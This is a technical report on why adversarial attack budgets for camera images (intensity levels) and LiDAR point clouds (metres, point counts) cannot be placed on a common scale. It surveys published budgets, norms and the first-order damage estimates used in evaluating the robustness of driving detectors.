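# Comparing adversarial perturbation budgets for camera images and LiDAR point clouds

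## How attack budgets are set for cameras and for LiDAR

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The change is usually small. In the classic case, it is faint noise computed for a particular model and added to a photograph, which the model then mislabels even though it looks the same to a person. Researchers use adversarial examples to measure how robust a model is. Each test needs a limit on the change, called the perturbation budget, because an attacker who could repaint the whole picture would always succeed.

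Setting an attack budget is more complicated for self-driving cars because they carry more than one kind of sensor. The budget for a camera image is a number of intensity levels, while the budget for LiDAR, the laser scanner on many of these cars, is a distance in metres or centimetres. A tester who attacks both sensors has to choose both numbers, and a conclusion such as "the camera is the weaker sensor" can depend on which numbers they choose.

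### The data, the models and the scores

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers for red, green and blue that run from 0 (dark) to 255 (full intensity). A LiDAR scanner sends out laser pulses and times their return, and each returning pulse gives one point with x, y and z coordinates in metres. The points from a full sweep form a point cloud. The scanner used to record KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, has 64 beams and a range of about 120 m. A point cloud is a list whose length changes from sweep to sweep, whereas an image of a given size always has the same number of entries in the same places.

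Object detectors use camera or LiDAR data to draw boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists. A fusion model combines data from two or more kinds of sensor, here camera and LiDAR. Adding LiDAR to cameras improves detection considerably on clean data. In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on nuScenes, a driving dataset with six cameras and a LiDAR. The five camera-only models had a mean average precision (mAP) between 29.2 and 37.0, and the two fusion models had 67.2 and 68.5.

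mAP is short for mean average precision. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the model found. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall and tends to cost precision. Average precision condenses that trade-off into one number for each class of object, and mAP is the mean over the classes. NDS, the nuScenes detection score, is half mAP; the other half comes from errors in the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes of the matched boxes. Higher is better for both. Some papers print the scores from 0 to 100 and others from 0 to 1, and LiDAR papers often give an mAP ratio, which is the score under attack divided by the clean score.

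### Searching for damage within a budget

Training a model means adjusting its parameters until its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are, becomes small. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and changes the input to make the loss large:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ budget

Here x is the clean input, δ the change, f the model, y the correct answer and L the loss. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change. Most image attacks use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single number in the input. With a budget of ε = 2, an attack can change a pixel value of 120 to anything from 118 to 122. The ℓ∞ norm doesn't limit how many values change, so the attack can also shift every other value in the image by up to 2. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has more than 1.2 million values.

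In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) wrote the same problem for a fusion model, with a bound ε on changes to the image and a bound γ on changes to the LiDAR points. A single-sensor attack leaves the other sensor's data unchanged, while a joint attack changes both. A mask in their formula confines the change to a chosen region. They ran some attacks over the whole input and others only inside the boxes around cars. An attack with ε = 2 over a full image is a different test from one with ε = 2 inside the car boxes, even though the bound is the same.

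Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate it with the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the input. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step. Every number moves by the full budget, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and bringing any value outside the budget back within it. BEVFormer, the best of the camera-only models that Zhu and colleagues tested, fell from 37.0 mAP to 6.3 under FGSM at ε = 1, and to 1.6 under ten-step PGD at the same ε. Neither method is guaranteed to find the most damaging input, so the model's true worst case may be lower still. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs so that it resists them,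 needs a budget for the same reason a test does.

### Pixel scales

Most software divides pixel values by 255 when it loads an image, so that they run from 0 to 1. The budget is divided by 255 too, so a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale becomes 8/255, or 0.03137, which many papers round to 0.031. The rounding lowers the budget by about a tenth of a level on the 0 to 255 scale. When a paper gives a number without a scale, readers can usually infer the scale from its size. On the 0 to 1 scale, a budget of 2 would permit any image, so a paper that reports 2 is presumably using the 0 to 255 scale.

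Many models add another step. They standardise the input, which means subtracting the mean μ of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation σ. After that the values no longer run from 0 to 1, and a budget of 8/255 applied to them means something else. Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, gives a procedure for this. The study is about predicting gold prices from charts drawn as greyscale images, but the arithmetic carries over to any image model. Ma always defines the budget on the raw 0 to 1 values and then converts three things:

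- the budget: ε becomes ε/σ
- the step size of the attack: α becomes α/σ
- the range of legal values: 0 to 1 becomes (0 − μ)/σ to (1 − μ)/σ

The mean μ doesn't appear in the first two because a perturbation is the difference between two inputs, and subtracting μ from both doesn't change that difference. It appears in the third because the legal range applies to the input values themselves.

Models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, commonly use σ = 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 to standardise red, green and blue. Dividing by these values converts a raw budget of 8/255 to 0.137, 0.140 and 0.139 for the three channels. With the usual red mean of 0.485, the valid range for standardised red is −2.12 to 2.25. An attacker who skipped the conversion and applied 8/255, or 0.031, to the standardised values would change red by only 8 × 0.229 = 1.8 levels instead of 8. The reported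 budget would be more than four times the actual one, and the model would look more robust than it is.

Published budgets vary widely, even after accounting for differences in scale. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, used 8/255 against models that answer questions about pictures. Ma's main tests in the same year ran from 0.25/255 to 1/255, with 2/255 as a stress test, and a quarter of a level often did clear damage. The largest of these budgets is 32 times the smallest. Neither study concerns driving. For driving cameras, Zhu and colleagues varied ε from 0.1 to 8, and Wang and colleagues trained with ε = 2.

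An 8-bit image file stores only whole levels, so a change of less than half a level to a stored image is lost when the result is saved. An attack at ε = 0.1/255 or 0.25/255 therefore has to change the values in software after the image is loaded. Results at these budgets are still informative about the model, but they assume an attacker with access to the processing pipeline. Khanmohammadi and colleagues instead saved each attacked picture as an 8-bit image and then checked that the attack still worked.

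### Bounds on moved LiDAR points

For LiDAR, the nearest counterpart to changing pixel values is moving points. Many LiDAR papers also write the budget for this movement as ε, but this report uses γ to distinguish it from the pixel budget. The budget is a length in metres, and papers use at least three conventions for what that length limits.

**Per-coordinate bound.** Wang and colleagues applied the ℓ∞ norm to the coordinates, so x, y and z may each change by up to γ. In adversarial training they used γ = 0.3 m for most of their models and 0.15 m for AVOD, an older fusion detector that was more sensitive to LiDAR attacks. The region open to each point is a cube with sides of 2γ. A point that uses its whole allowance on all three axes travels

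√(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.3 × √3 ≈ 0.52 m

With a budget of 0.3 m per coordinate, an attack can move a LiDAR point 0.52 m, which is 73% further than the stated budget. FGSM does this to every point whose gradient is nonzero in all three coordinates, because it moves each coordinate by the full amount. The distance allowed also depends on direction. A point can move only 0.3 m straight ahead, but 0.42 m along a diagonal in the ground plane. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees can therefore put a shift that was within budget outside it, even though the scene is the same.

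A **per-point bound** limits the straight-line distance that each point moves. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, enforced it by clipping. After each step of the attack, they pulled any point more than γ from its original position straight back toward that position until the distance was exactly γ. For example, a shift of 6 cm on each axis is within a per-coordinate bound of 10 cm, but its length is 10.4 cm, so clipping to a per-point bound of 10 cm shortens it to about 5.8 cm on each axis.

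A per-point bound of γ lets each point move anywhere within a ball of radius γ, which has just over half the volume of the cube allowed by a per-coordinate bound of γ. Any perturbation within a per-point bound of 0.3 m also satisfies a per-coordinate bound of 0.3 m, and any perturbation within that per-coordinate bound satisfies a per-point bound of 0.52 m. A per-coordinate bound of 0.3 m therefore lies between per-point bounds of 0.3 m and 0.52 m, but no single factor converts one convention to the other.

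Zhang and colleagues used six values of γ from 0.5 to 10 cm, and recent work has used the same values. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) uses all six. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for attacking LiDAR models, uses the largest three (5, 7 and 10 cm). The 0.3 m budget used by Wang and colleagues is three times the largest of these values, but it allows a point to move up to 5.2 times as far.

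A tester can also treat the changes to all the points as one long list and bound its norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest entry, so bounding it gives the per-coordinate bound again. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, so the distance each point can move depends on how far the others move. With a total ℓ2 budget of 10 cm for a cloud of 100,000 points, one point can move the full 10 cm if all the others stay where they are. If they all move equally, each can move 10 cm ÷ √100,000, or about 0.3 mm. This equal share shrinks as the cloud gets denser, while a per-point bound stays the same.

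A bound on each point is easy to confuse in writing with a bound on the whole cloud. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues describe a single ℓ2 ball around the original point cloud, but their formula clips each point separately. Their Chamfer distances show that they bounded each point. The Chamfer distance is the average squared distance from a point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, summed over both directions. At 10 cm, they report a value of 0.0153. A per-point bound of 0.1 m allows values up to 0.02, whereas a single ball of that radius around a cloud of 100,000 points allows at most 0.0000002.

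Gkillas and colleagues use whole-input norms in their attacks on segmentation models, which label every part of a scene. The models take the LiDAR sweep as a range image, a grid of distances. The ℓ2 budgets are 3, 6 and 9 and the ℓ∞ budgets are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, all without a unit. An ℓ2 budget of 9, spread evenly over the 64 × 1024 = 65,536 cells of one of their grids, allows a change of 0.035 per cell, about a third of what the smallest ℓ∞ budget allows in every cell. As with standardised pixels, the physical size of a change depends on how the values are scaled. A change of 0.5 is half a metre if the cells hold metres, but 5 m if the model divides distances by a standard deviation of, say, 10 m.

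### Single objects scaled to a sphere

Much point cloud research involves classifying single objects, such as chairs or aeroplanes, rather than analysing driving scenes. The objects are often computer-drawn shapes. Researchers usually centre each object at the origin and scale it to fit inside a unit sphere, with its farthest point at distance 1 from the centre. A budget of 0.05 then means 5% of the object's radius, not 0.05 metres.

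In metres, a normalised budget of 0.05 is 0.05 × R, where R is the real distance from the object's centre to its farthest point. This gives 12.5 cm for a car with a radius of 2.5 m and 2 cm for a traffic cone with a radius of 0.4 m. The budget in metres therefore varies with object size, even within a single test, and is undefined for a computer-drawn shape with no stated size. A budget of 0.05 in a classification paper should not be read as 5 cm or equated with a 5 cm budget in a driving paper.

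### Added and removed points

All of these bounds assume that every attacked point has an original position and a new one. They cannot describe adding a point, which has no original position, or deleting one, which leaves no new position. Images do not have this problem because an attacker changes pixel values without adding or removing pixels. In a LiDAR sweep, however, adding and deleting points are among the most natural attacks. Imitating a deletion by moving the point out of the way, for instance behind a building, might take tens of metres of budget.

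When an attack removes or adds points, testers limit the number or percentage of points instead. Zhang and colleagues removed between 0.1% and 2% of the points in a sweep, choosing them by saliency, the size of the gradient of the loss at each point. They removed the points in ten rounds and recomputed the gradient each time. They also added 164 points to each KITTI sweep and 500 to each sweep from Waymo's driving dataset, where the clouds are denser. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues removed up to 1.5% of the points and added 300. Gkillas and colleagues removed 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%, and also added 300.

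Removing a small percentage of LiDAR points can have a large effect. In a sweep of 100,000 points, 0.1% is 100 points, and Waymo's harder category includes objects with one to five points each. An attacker who removes the right 100 can delete several distant road users completely.

Added points need a second limit, on where they may go. In these three studies, each new point starts at the position of a salient real point, and the attack then moves it by up to a set distance. Zhang and colleagues set this distance between 5 cm and 1 m, while they let real points move by at most 10 cm. A paper can therefore use the same letter for both budgets, even in attacks on the same cloud. Gkillas and colleagues also ran an attack without access to gradients, which they limited to 20 added points within half a metre of the target's box and 1,000 queries to the model.

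The Chamfer distance is a poor common budget for all three kinds of change, although it can compare clouds with different numbers of points and papers report it as a measure of how noticeable an attack is. Zhang and colleagues define it with unsquared distances and Anagnostopoulos and colleagues with squared ones, so their values have different units. The Chamfer distance also does not track how much an attack harms detection. In simulated driving data, Gkillas and colleagues found that removing 1.5% of the points gave a Chamfer distance of 0.200 and left the SECOND detector with 85% of its clean mAP, while moving points by up to 10 cm gave only 0.015 and left it with 73%.

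Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, treat shifted, added and dropped points as separate attacks. They expect added points to hurt detectors that sort the cloud into vertical columns, shifted points to hurt those that sort it into small boxes, and dropped points to hurt those that look for peaks in a map of likely object centres. This is a good reason to report the three separately, since a single LiDAR score would depend on the mix of attacks as well as their size.

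The benchmark in *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) departs furthest from displacement bounds, because it has none. It simulates an attacker with a laser at the roadside. To create a phantom car, it replays points from a real one, using 100 to 200 points at the easy setting, 300 to 500 at the medium setting and 500 to 1,000 at the hard setting. These counts are based on real hardware, which injected 140 points in an early device and up to 4,200 in a later one. To hide a car, the simulated attack deletes points inside a sector aimed at it, 10 to 60 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. It removes 90% to 100% of the points in the sector, and the rate is 100% when the sector is 20 degrees wide.

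Removal "by percentage" thus has two meanings. The gradient-based studies remove a share of the whole sweep, choosing individual points from anywhere in it, while ATLAS removes a share of one sector, and the laser's aim determines which points are lost. A 2% budget and a 90% budget may therefore both be reasonable, and the 2% attack isn't necessarily weaker. ATLAS also limits the attack in time, alternating runs of 32 clean frames and 32 attacked frames, with each run lasting about 3.2 seconds.

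### Budgets in use

The table lists the budgets from eight studies, most recent first, in each study's own units. Wang and colleagues' values are the ones they used in adversarial training.

| Study | Year | Sensor | Norm or limit | Unit | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gkillas and colleagues | 2026 | LiDAR | Per-point bound | cm | 5, 7, 10 |
| | | | Points removed | % of sweep | 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
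| | | | Points added | count; m from start | 300; 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 |
| | | | ℓ2 over whole range image | none stated | 3, 6, 9 |
| | | | ℓ∞ over whole range image | none stated | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 2026 | Images, not driving | ℓ∞ | 0 to 1 scale | 8/255 |
| Zhang and colleagues (ATLAS) | 2026 | LiDAR | Points added | count | 100 to 1,000 |
| | | | Points removed | sector width; % of sector | 10° to 60°; 90 to 100 |
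| Ma | 2026 | Images, not driving | ℓ∞ | 0 to 1 scale | 0.25/255 to 1/255 |
| Anagnostopoulos and colleagues | 2025 | LiDAR, simulated | Per-point bound | cm | 0.5 to 10 |
| | | | Points removed | % of sweep | up to 1.5 |
| | | | Points added | count; m from start | 300; 0.05 to 1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2023 | Camera | ℓ∞ | 0 to 255 scale | 0.1 to 8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2022 | LiDAR | Per-point bound | cm | 0.5 to 10 |
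| | | | Points removed | % of sweep | 0.1 to 2 |
| | | | Points added | count; m from start | 164 or 500; 0.05 to 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2020 | Camera | ℓ∞ | 0 to 255 scale | 2 |
| | | LiDAR | Per-coordinate bound | m | 0.3; 0.15 for AVOD |

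## Why intensity levels and metres have no common scale

A tester could avoid choosing two budgets by joining the image and the point cloud into one list of numbers and putting a single ℓ∞ bound on it. Suppose the bound is 0.03, with pixels on the 0 to 1 scale and coordinates in metres. An attack can then change each pixel value by up to 0.03 × 255 = 7.65 intensity levels and each coordinate by up to 3 cm. If the same point cloud is stored in centimetres, the same bound allows each coordinate to change by only 0.03 cm, or 0.3 mm. This is a 99% reduction in the LiDAR limit, while the camera limit is unchanged.

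### One bound for both sensors

The model can be the same in both tests. If the colleague divides every coordinate by 100 before it enters the network, the network receives the same numbers and draws the same boxes. Both testers are then attacking the same model on the same scenes at "0.03", but they will report different LiDAR robustness. Since the reported robustness changes with the storage unit, it can't be a property of the model.

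Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards fully covariant machine learning* that a sound method should give equivalent results in any units, because investigators choose the units. They warn that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms often break this rule. The sizes of 5 intensity levels and 0.3 metres can't be compared, so a list containing both has no largest entry for the ℓ∞ norm to return. The ℓ2 norm doesn't work here either, because it would add squared levels to squared metres.

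In *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) attacked models that map images, audio, point clouds and other data into one common space. They used the same ℓ∞ budgets, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, for every kind of data. At 2/255, the accuracy of the UniBind model fell from 82.9% to 4.0% on ImageNet photographs, and from 71.8% to 0.0% on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-drawn objects that they attacked as point clouds. They call point clouds and audio "especially vulnerable".

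A budget of 2/255 is two intensity levels in a photograph, but in a point cloud it is 0.0078 of the coordinates' unit of length. That is 0.8% of the object's radius if the shape fills a unit sphere, and 0.08% if it fills a sphere of radius 10. UniBind clearly fails on point clouds at the scale Liao and colleagues used, but the comparison with photographs depends on that scale. At a larger scale, point-cloud accuracy might have stayed well above 4%.

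### A first-order estimate of the damage

Separate budgets for the two sensors avoid this problem because each has its own unit. Estimating how much damage each budget can do makes it clearer what a tester can conclude from them.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the paper that introduced FGSM, started from a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. For a neural network, the gradient of the loss plays the part of the weights, at least for small changes. Write gᵢ for the i-th entry of the gradient. A small change δ then raises the loss by about

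ΔL ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under an ℓ∞ bound, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, and the best choice is the FGSM step, δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). Every term becomes ε|gᵢ|, so

ΔL ≈ ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

The sum of absolute values is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved a version of this for every ℓp norm. Applied to the two sensors, it gives

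camera damage ≈ ε × G_cam

LiDAR damage ≈ γ × G_lid

where G_cam is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient over all pixel values, in loss per level, and G_lid is the same norm over all point coordinates, in loss per metre. (This is for a per-coordinate bound. For a per-point bound, G_lid is the sum of the lengths of the points' gradients, which is between 58% and 100% of the ℓ1 norm.)

Both products are amounts of loss, because levels times loss per level is loss, and so is metres times loss per metre. They also survive a change of unit. In centimetres, a γ of 0.3 becomes 30 and every slope becomes a hundred times smaller, which leaves the product where it was. So it is perfectly meaningful to say that one attack did more damage than the other. The trouble appears when the tester turns this into a statement about the sensors:

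LiDAR damage ÷ camera damage ≈ (γ/ε) × (G_lid/G_cam)

The first factor is the ratio of two numbers that the tester picked, and the second describes the model and the scene. Tripling γ triples the LiDAR damage relative to the camera damage, so as long as the model responds to both sensors, the tester can make either one look weaker by changing γ/ε. Wang and colleagues use different letters for the two budgets for this reason, and they call perturbations to the two inputs "not directly comparable".

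Mathematical guarantees can have the same problem. *SAGG* (2026), a paper on training models that combine several kinds of data, includes a certified radius, a size of change that provably cannot alter the model's answer. When only one input changes, the radius is the model's margin (the lead of the right answer over the runner-up) divided by twice its sensitivity to that input. This radius would be in intensity levels for a camera and in metres for a LiDAR, and both are sound. For simultaneous changes, the guarantee adds the squared sensitivities to all inputs, adds the squared sizes of all changes, and requires the product of the two sums' square roots to stay below half the margin. With a camera and a LiDAR, both sums would mix units.

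Suppose an invented model has a margin of 1 and sensitivities of 0.1 per level and 2 per metre, and an attack has a total size of 2 levels on the image and 0.1 m on the cloud. The product of combined sensitivity and combined size is 4.0 with lengths in metres, 1.0 in centimetres and 0.4 in units of 5 cm. Only the last is below the limit of 0.5. The theorem is true in every unit, but whether it covers this attack depends on the tester's unit of length. Multiplying sensitivity by size for each sensor and then adding, as the first-order estimate does, gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 in any unit.

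An attacker who wants to divide a single budget between sensors also needs a common scale. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, built an attack that gives more of the budget to the inputs where gradient and magnitude are large. They perturb the features that the model's encoders compute, and they set each budget as a fraction of the size of those features. Dividing by a reference quantity removes the units, and the choice of reference then determines how perturbations to different sensors compare, as γ/ε did before.

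### How the number of pixels and points enters

The ℓ1 norm has one term for every number in the input. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contributes about 1.2 million terms, and a cloud of 100,000 points contributes 300,000. If the average slope stayed the same, the same ε would do four times as much damage to an image with four times as many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues used this reasoning about linear models to explain how tiny changes can add up to a large effect.

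Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the estimate for neural networks. Networks usually start with weights scaled by 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. The damage at the start of training therefore grows with √n, so four times as many pixels means about twice the damage. In their experiments, this growth persisted after training, although a stronger penalty on large gradients reduced it.

Point clouds may not follow this rule. In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) designed a network that computes K features for every point and keeps only the largest value of each feature across the cloud. They proved that at most K points determine the output. A tiny movement of any other point therefore generally leaves the output unchanged, so its slopes are zero, and doubling the number of points on an object need not increase the ℓ1 norm. A larger movement can change the output, because a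 point that had no influence may then have the largest value of some feature.

A sharper camera or a denser LiDAR can therefore change the damage done at a given budget, and we can't tell by how much from ε, γ or the number of inputs. The image above has four times as many numbers as the point cloud, but that doesn't make the camera four times as vulnerable.

### Conversion rates and break-even rates

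Using two budgets to decide which sensor is weaker treats those budgets as equal. This implies a conversion rate, which is the number of metres of point displacement treated as equal to one intensity level. With ε = 2 levels and γ = 0.3 m, the rate is 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 m per level.

In an invented example, a fusion model loses 3 mAP points per intensity level of camera budget and 40 points per metre of LiDAR budget, and both losses grow linearly.

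| ε (levels) | γ (m) | Conversion rate (m per level) | Camera attack costs | LiDAR attack costs | Sensor that looks weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 6 points | 12 points | LiDAR |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 6 points | 6 points | Neither |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 6 points | 4 points | Camera |

The model is the same in every row. The middle row gives its break-even rate of 3 ÷ 40 = 0.075 m per level, the conversion rate at which attacks on the two sensors do equal damage. Unlike the verdict in the last column, this rate doesn't depend on the tester's budgets, and storing distances in centimetres only changes how it is written, to 7.5 cm per level. Which sensor of this model is weaker therefore depends on the conversion rate chosen. LiDAR is weaker if one level counts as more than 7.5 cm, and the camera is weaker if it counts as less.

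Using the same numerical bound for both sensors also sets an implicit conversion rate. If pixels range from 0 to 1 and coordinates are in metres, a shared bound equates one intensity level, 1/255 of the pixel range, with 1/255 of a metre, or 3.9 mm. Wang and colleagues did not treat their training budgets for the two sensors as equal, but a tester who did would be using a rate of 0.15 m per level, which is 38 times as high. The invented model's weaker sensor would be the camera under the shared bound but the LiDAR under the training budgets.

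Damage doesn't stay proportional to the budget as the budget grows. The first-order formula is exact only for infinitesimally small changes, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it predicted the damage to image classifiers well. A detection score also can't fall below zero. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, BEVFormer lost 30.7 of its 37.0 mAP points to FGSM at ε = 1. At ε = 2 it could lose at most 37.0, or 18.5 per level. The break-even rate therefore changes with the budget, and a tester has to state the ε at which it holds. To find the rate, the tester would attack the camera at that ε, raise γ until the LiDAR attack does the same damage, and divide γ by ε.

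Even that procedure can give more than one answer. When Gkillas and colleagues added points to KITTI sweeps, the SECOND detector kept 65.28% of its clean mAP when the new points could move up to 0.5 m from their starting positions, but 71.12% when the limit was 0.7 m. They suggest that the larger budget moved the points away from where they did the most harm. If a fusion model had a LiDAR curve of this shape, a camera attack that left it with 68% of its clean mAP would probably match the LiDAR attack at two distances, one below 0.5 m and one above. A larger budget should never weaken an ideal attack, because the attacker doesn't have to use the extra distance. The recovery therefore also shows that the search did not find the worst case at 0.7 m.

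### Prices in place of distances

In attacks on tabular data, such as bank records, the units problem arises within a single input, because one column may hold a salary and the next an age. In *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020) reject the usual ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances for such data because of the "vastly different feature scales", and instead try to change as few columns as possible. Counting changes would not help much with a camera and a LiDAR, since the tester would then have to decide how many changed pixels are equivalent to one changed point.

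*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) replaces distance with cost. In its example, a fraudster trying to get a payment past a detector can change the amount or the phone that sends it. There is no sensible distance between an Android phone and an iPhone, but switching costs a certain amount of money. The budget is a sum in dollars, and each change uses up some of it. These costs give an explicit conversion rate between the two kinds of change, based on knowledge of the attacker. The defender needs only a lower bound on the costs, because a model that resists an attacker with low costs also resists one with higher costs.

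In principle, a change of one intensity level and a displacement of one metre could be compared by how difficult each is for an attacker to produce. That would require information about equipment, access and effort, which ε and γ do not include. The difficulty would probably not be proportional to distance either, since a laser that can move a point by 10 cm may be able to move it by 10 m just as easily.

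### Differences that remain after rescaling

Even a well-founded conversion rate between intensity levels and metres only determines the size of the numbers and does not make camera images and LiDAR point clouds any more alike.

Pixel values are bounded, so no camera budget above 255 levels makes sense, and a budget of 2 is 0.8% of that ceiling. Metres have no such ceiling unless the tester sets one, such as the sensor's range. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, contrast the "compact and ordered" structure of images with the irregular structure of point clouds. A point cloud is a set, and as Qi and colleagues point out, a network should give the same output whatever order the points come in. If two points 10 m apart trade places, each moves 10 m, which is far outside any budget in use, but the cloud is unchanged, whereas swapping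 two pixels of different colours changes the image.

The problem remains when the point cloud is turned into a grid. For their main models, Wang and colleagues projected the points onto the camera image to make a depth map, and added a second map of the distance between each filled-in pixel and the nearest real point. One of their fusion models takes a grid with five channels, three of colour and two from LiDAR. The colour and LiDAR channels have the same shape but different units. The attack moves the points before the projection, so γ doesn't limit the change in the depth map. A point on a car 10 m away that moves 0.3 m sideways can land on a pixel that used to show a wall at 40 m, changing the depth there by 30 m.

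Colour and geometry perturbations also differ in whether they change the correct answer. Changing the intensity of a car's pixels by 2 levels leaves the car where it is. If an attack moves every LiDAR point on the car 0.3 m to the left, the points now describe a car 0.3 m further left. A detector that draws its box there is correct for that input, but the test still counts a 0.3 m error. With a large enough γ, the measured error therefore includes both model mistakes and real changes in what the data describe. A small ε on an image causes almost no such changes.

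LiDAR errors also differ by direction. The scanner fires its pulses at preset angles and measures only the distance. *FAST-LIVO2* (2024), a system that tracks its own motion with LiDAR, a camera and inertial sensors, splits the uncertainty of each point into a range part along the beam and a bearing part across it. Only the range part grows when the beam hits a surface at a slant, because the spot of light then spans different depths. *NM-LIO* (2026) also models range and bearing noise separately, with separate values for each scanner.

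At short range, LiDAR errors are mainly along the beam. *Accurate Alignment Inspection System for Low-resolution Automotive and Mobility LiDAR* (2020) considers a target 2.5 m away, with depth noise of 30 mm and a sideways error of up to 9 mm. The sideways error comes from the 0.2-degree gap between neighbouring pulses, so it grows with distance and passes 30 mm at about 9 m. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026), a study of climbing robots, simulates LiDAR noise with a standard deviation of 2 cm in the measured distance and varies the direction only within the beam's 0.625-degree cone.

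A cube or a ball around each point doesn't reflect this structure. With γ = 0.3 m, an attack may move a point 20 m away by 0.3 m across the beam, which is an angle of 0.86 degrees, or about four gaps between pulses spaced 0.2 degrees apart. For a point 5 m away, the same move spans 17 gaps. A move of 0.3 m along the beam doesn't change the angle at any distance. Scaling γ by a single factor can't correct for this, because the effect of a move across the beam, relative to one along it, depends on the point's distance. This problem doesn't arise for pixel values, because each one can only go up or down.

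### The objection that both budgets are small

A practical reader may find it too strict to say that the two budgets can't be compared, since two intensity levels out of 255 and a few centimetres in a street scene are both small changes. On that view, if a model withstands one and fails under the other, the difference must be informative.

For images, "small" has a fairly definite meaning. Goodfellow and colleagues tied it to precision, because a classifier has no good reason to react to changes too small for an 8-bit image to store. The other common standard is whether people can see the change. The acceptable size still depends on the content, though. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, or 64 levels, on handwritten digits, because those pictures are almost pure black and white and people can still read them after the change.

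The visual standard doesn't apply to LiDAR because, as Sun and colleagues note, people don't look at point clouds. Equipment, rather than stealth, limits the attacker. The laser setup Sun and colleagues used could add up to 200 points within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees, with a precision of only about 10 cm. Sensor accuracy gives another standard. The Velodyne VLP-16, a common scanner, has a documented range accuracy of ±3 cm, according to *Optimising the selection of samples for robust lidar camera calibration* (2021). By that standard, a budget of 3 cm is small and one of 0.3 m is ten times too large, but a tester who judges by the size of a car might accept both.

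Budgets described as "small" also vary too widely to fix a conversion rate. In the driving studies, camera budgets run from 0.1 to 8 levels and LiDAR budgets from 0.5 cm to 0.3 m. Pairing the smallest LiDAR budget with the largest camera budget gives about 0.0006 m per level, while the opposite pairing gives 3 m per level, which is 4,800 times as much. The invented model's break-even rate of 0.075 m per level lies well inside that range, so a tester could find either sensor weaker, depending on which two small budgets they took from the literature.

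## Keeping two budgets and comparing within one sensor

A tester can avoid choosing a conversion rate between the two sensors by keeping the camera budget in intensity levels and the LiDAR budget in metres, and comparing models only under the same attack on the same sensor. If one detector keeps more of its mAP than another under a camera attack at ε = 2, that result doesn't depend on how many centimetres are treated as equivalent to two intensity levels.

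### A bound for each sensor

Wang and colleagues designed their 2020 study around this idea. In their formula, I is the set of sensors under attack, and each sensor i in the set has its own change δᵢ, mask mᵢ and bound εᵢ:

maximise L(f(…, xᵢ + δᵢ · mᵢ, …), y)

subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ for each sensor i in I, and δᵢ = 0 for the others

For a camera and a LiDAR, the two bounds are ε and γ, and no norm mixes levels with metres.

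To compare fusion models with single-sensor models, they built four detectors on YOLOv4, a network that draws 2D boxes on the camera image. The early-fusion model stacks the colour and LiDAR channels at the input. The late-fusion model extracts features from each sensor separately and joins them near the end. Of the other two, one takes only the camera image and the other only the LiDAR depth map. They trained all four from scratch because a network pretrained on photographs might rely on the camera and ignore the LiDAR. They then used PGD to attack the first frame of each validation sequence in the Waymo dataset, 202 frames in all.

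On clean data, early fusion scored 0.361 mAP, late fusion 0.350, the image-only model 0.322 and the LiDAR-only model 0.238. With so few test frames, the 0.011 gap between the two fusion models may be noise, but both scored well above the LiDAR-only model.

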